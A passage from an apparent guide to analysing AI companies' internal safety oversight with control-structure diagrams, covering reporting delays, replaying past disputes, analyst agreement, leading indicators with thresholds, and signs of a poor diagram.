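Delay estimates are most useful when the analyst adds them up along a whole path. Suppose a test result takes 1 to 3 days to reach a manager, the manager takes 5 to 20 days to pass it on, and the safety committee takes 7 to 14 days to decide. The path takes 13 to 37 days. If the release is 30 days away, the decision may come too late, even though each step looks reasonably quick by itself. The three steps are unlikely to all be slow by chance, but they could be if the whole company is rushing towards the same launch. The analyst should mark any path whose longer estimate exceeds the time available.

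### Replaying a past case and comparing analysts

An analyst can test the diagram by tracing a real dispute through it, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023. A diagram of the formal structure shows nothing that would reverse the board's decision. To account for the chief executive's reinstatement, the analyst has to add a dashed arrow from staff to the board and another from Microsoft to the staff.

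Adding arrows until the diagram fits a known outcome proves little, so the analyst should then test the diagram on a case that wasn't used to draw it. A slow or failed protest is especially useful. Amazon paused police use of its facial recognition two years after employees protested in a letter, and other events may have caused the pause. If the analyst traces the letter through the diagram and predicts a quick success, the diagram probably assumes too much about what letters can do. It also helps to have a colleague who doesn't know the outcome trace the case.

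A second check is for two analysts to draw the structure separately from the same sources. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to produce different structures and different hazards, and regard this as normal for such methods. Agreement can be measured by dividing the number of arrows both analysts drew by the number that either drew. If one draws 20 arrows, the other draws 24, and 15 match, agreement is 15 out of 29, or about 52%. The arrows they disagree about are more informative than the percentage. If most of those are dashed, the analysts agree on the formal structure and need better evidence about the staff.

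Two people who read the same company framework can miss the same thing, so high agreement doesn't mean the diagram is right. The Dutch study is a useful model for finding such gaps. Six people annotated maps of the Avola system, and the researchers merged the results, using colour to show what each group had added. Civil society staff added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the courts. Municipal staff added the political bodies that commission and approve the system. The ombudsman's staff added least, and one of them said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

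The study had six participants, so it can't show how such groups differ in general. But it suggests that an analyst of an AI company should ask an evaluator, a manager and a former employee to mark up the draft separately. If they are in the same room, the evaluator may not want to correct the manager. Showing each person's contributions in a different colour also preserves disagreements that a final version would hide, though in a small company the colours could reveal who said what.

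### Leading indicators

Every arrow depends on assumptions that can stop being true. Leveson and Thomas define an assumption-based leading indicator as a warning sign that such an assumption is broken, dangerously weak or changing. For each indicator, they ask the analyst to record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it fails. The table gives three examples for an AI company, with thresholds that an analyst would adjust.

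| Indicator | Assumption | How to check | When | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered reports | Someone with power to act answers each safety report in time | Count reports with no proper answer after five working days | Monthly, and before each release | Send them to the safety committee and hold the release until it decides |
| Safety-team departures | Enough people remain who can run each critical test and challenge the result | Count those people, and have someone outside management interview leavers | At each departure, and every quarter | Bring in outside evaluators and delay any release that depends on the test |
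| Lost access | The staff expected to notice a problem can see the evidence | Compare access lists with the diagram | Whenever the company restricts or reorganises a project | Restore access, or give the task to someone who has it |

Each of these counts can change for more than one reason. Unanswered reports may fall to zero because managers have improved or because employees have stopped reporting, so the analyst should also track how many reports come in. Several evaluators can also leave in the same quarter by chance. If each of 12 evaluators has a 15% chance of leaving in a year, spread evenly, two or more will leave in about 7% of quarters. An alarm set at two departures in a quarter would go off in roughly one year out of four even if nothing was wrong. That false alarm rate is acceptable if the alarm leads to interviews, but too high if it halts every project.

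Some assumptions need checking only after a particular event, which Leveson and Thomas call a signpost. For staff influence, signposts might include a stock market listing, a new confidentiality agreement or a decision to hand a team's work to AI agents, which leaves fewer people who could notice a problem or object to it.

Someone must also be willing to act on an indicator. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company whose engineers judged in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. Its composition and manufacture changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The designers of a new plant still assumed it was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. Leveson and Thomas say one cause of such inaction is defensive avoidance, in which people doubt or ignore a warning that is stressful or conflicts with their other goals. They recommend agreeing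 on the response in advance, and suggest that an independent body may need to do the monitoring. At an AI company, an executive who wants a launch to go ahead should not decide whether three resignations are a warning sign.

### Signs of a poor diagram

Most of these faults are visible without knowing the company well:

- Reports go up to managers, but no arrow brings an answer back.
- The diagram shows who can widen a model's use, and neither names anyone who can narrow it nor marks the gap.
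- Staff only ever oppose risky releases, as if they never had a financial reason to want one.
- A box has a label such as "safety culture", with no action that anyone could take or check.
- Every arrow comes from company documents, and nobody who works there has seen the draft.
- The arrows have no delays, or the diagram has no date.
- A reader could work out which employee is likely to object next.
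- The company's safety argument fails once the analyst deletes the dashed lines.
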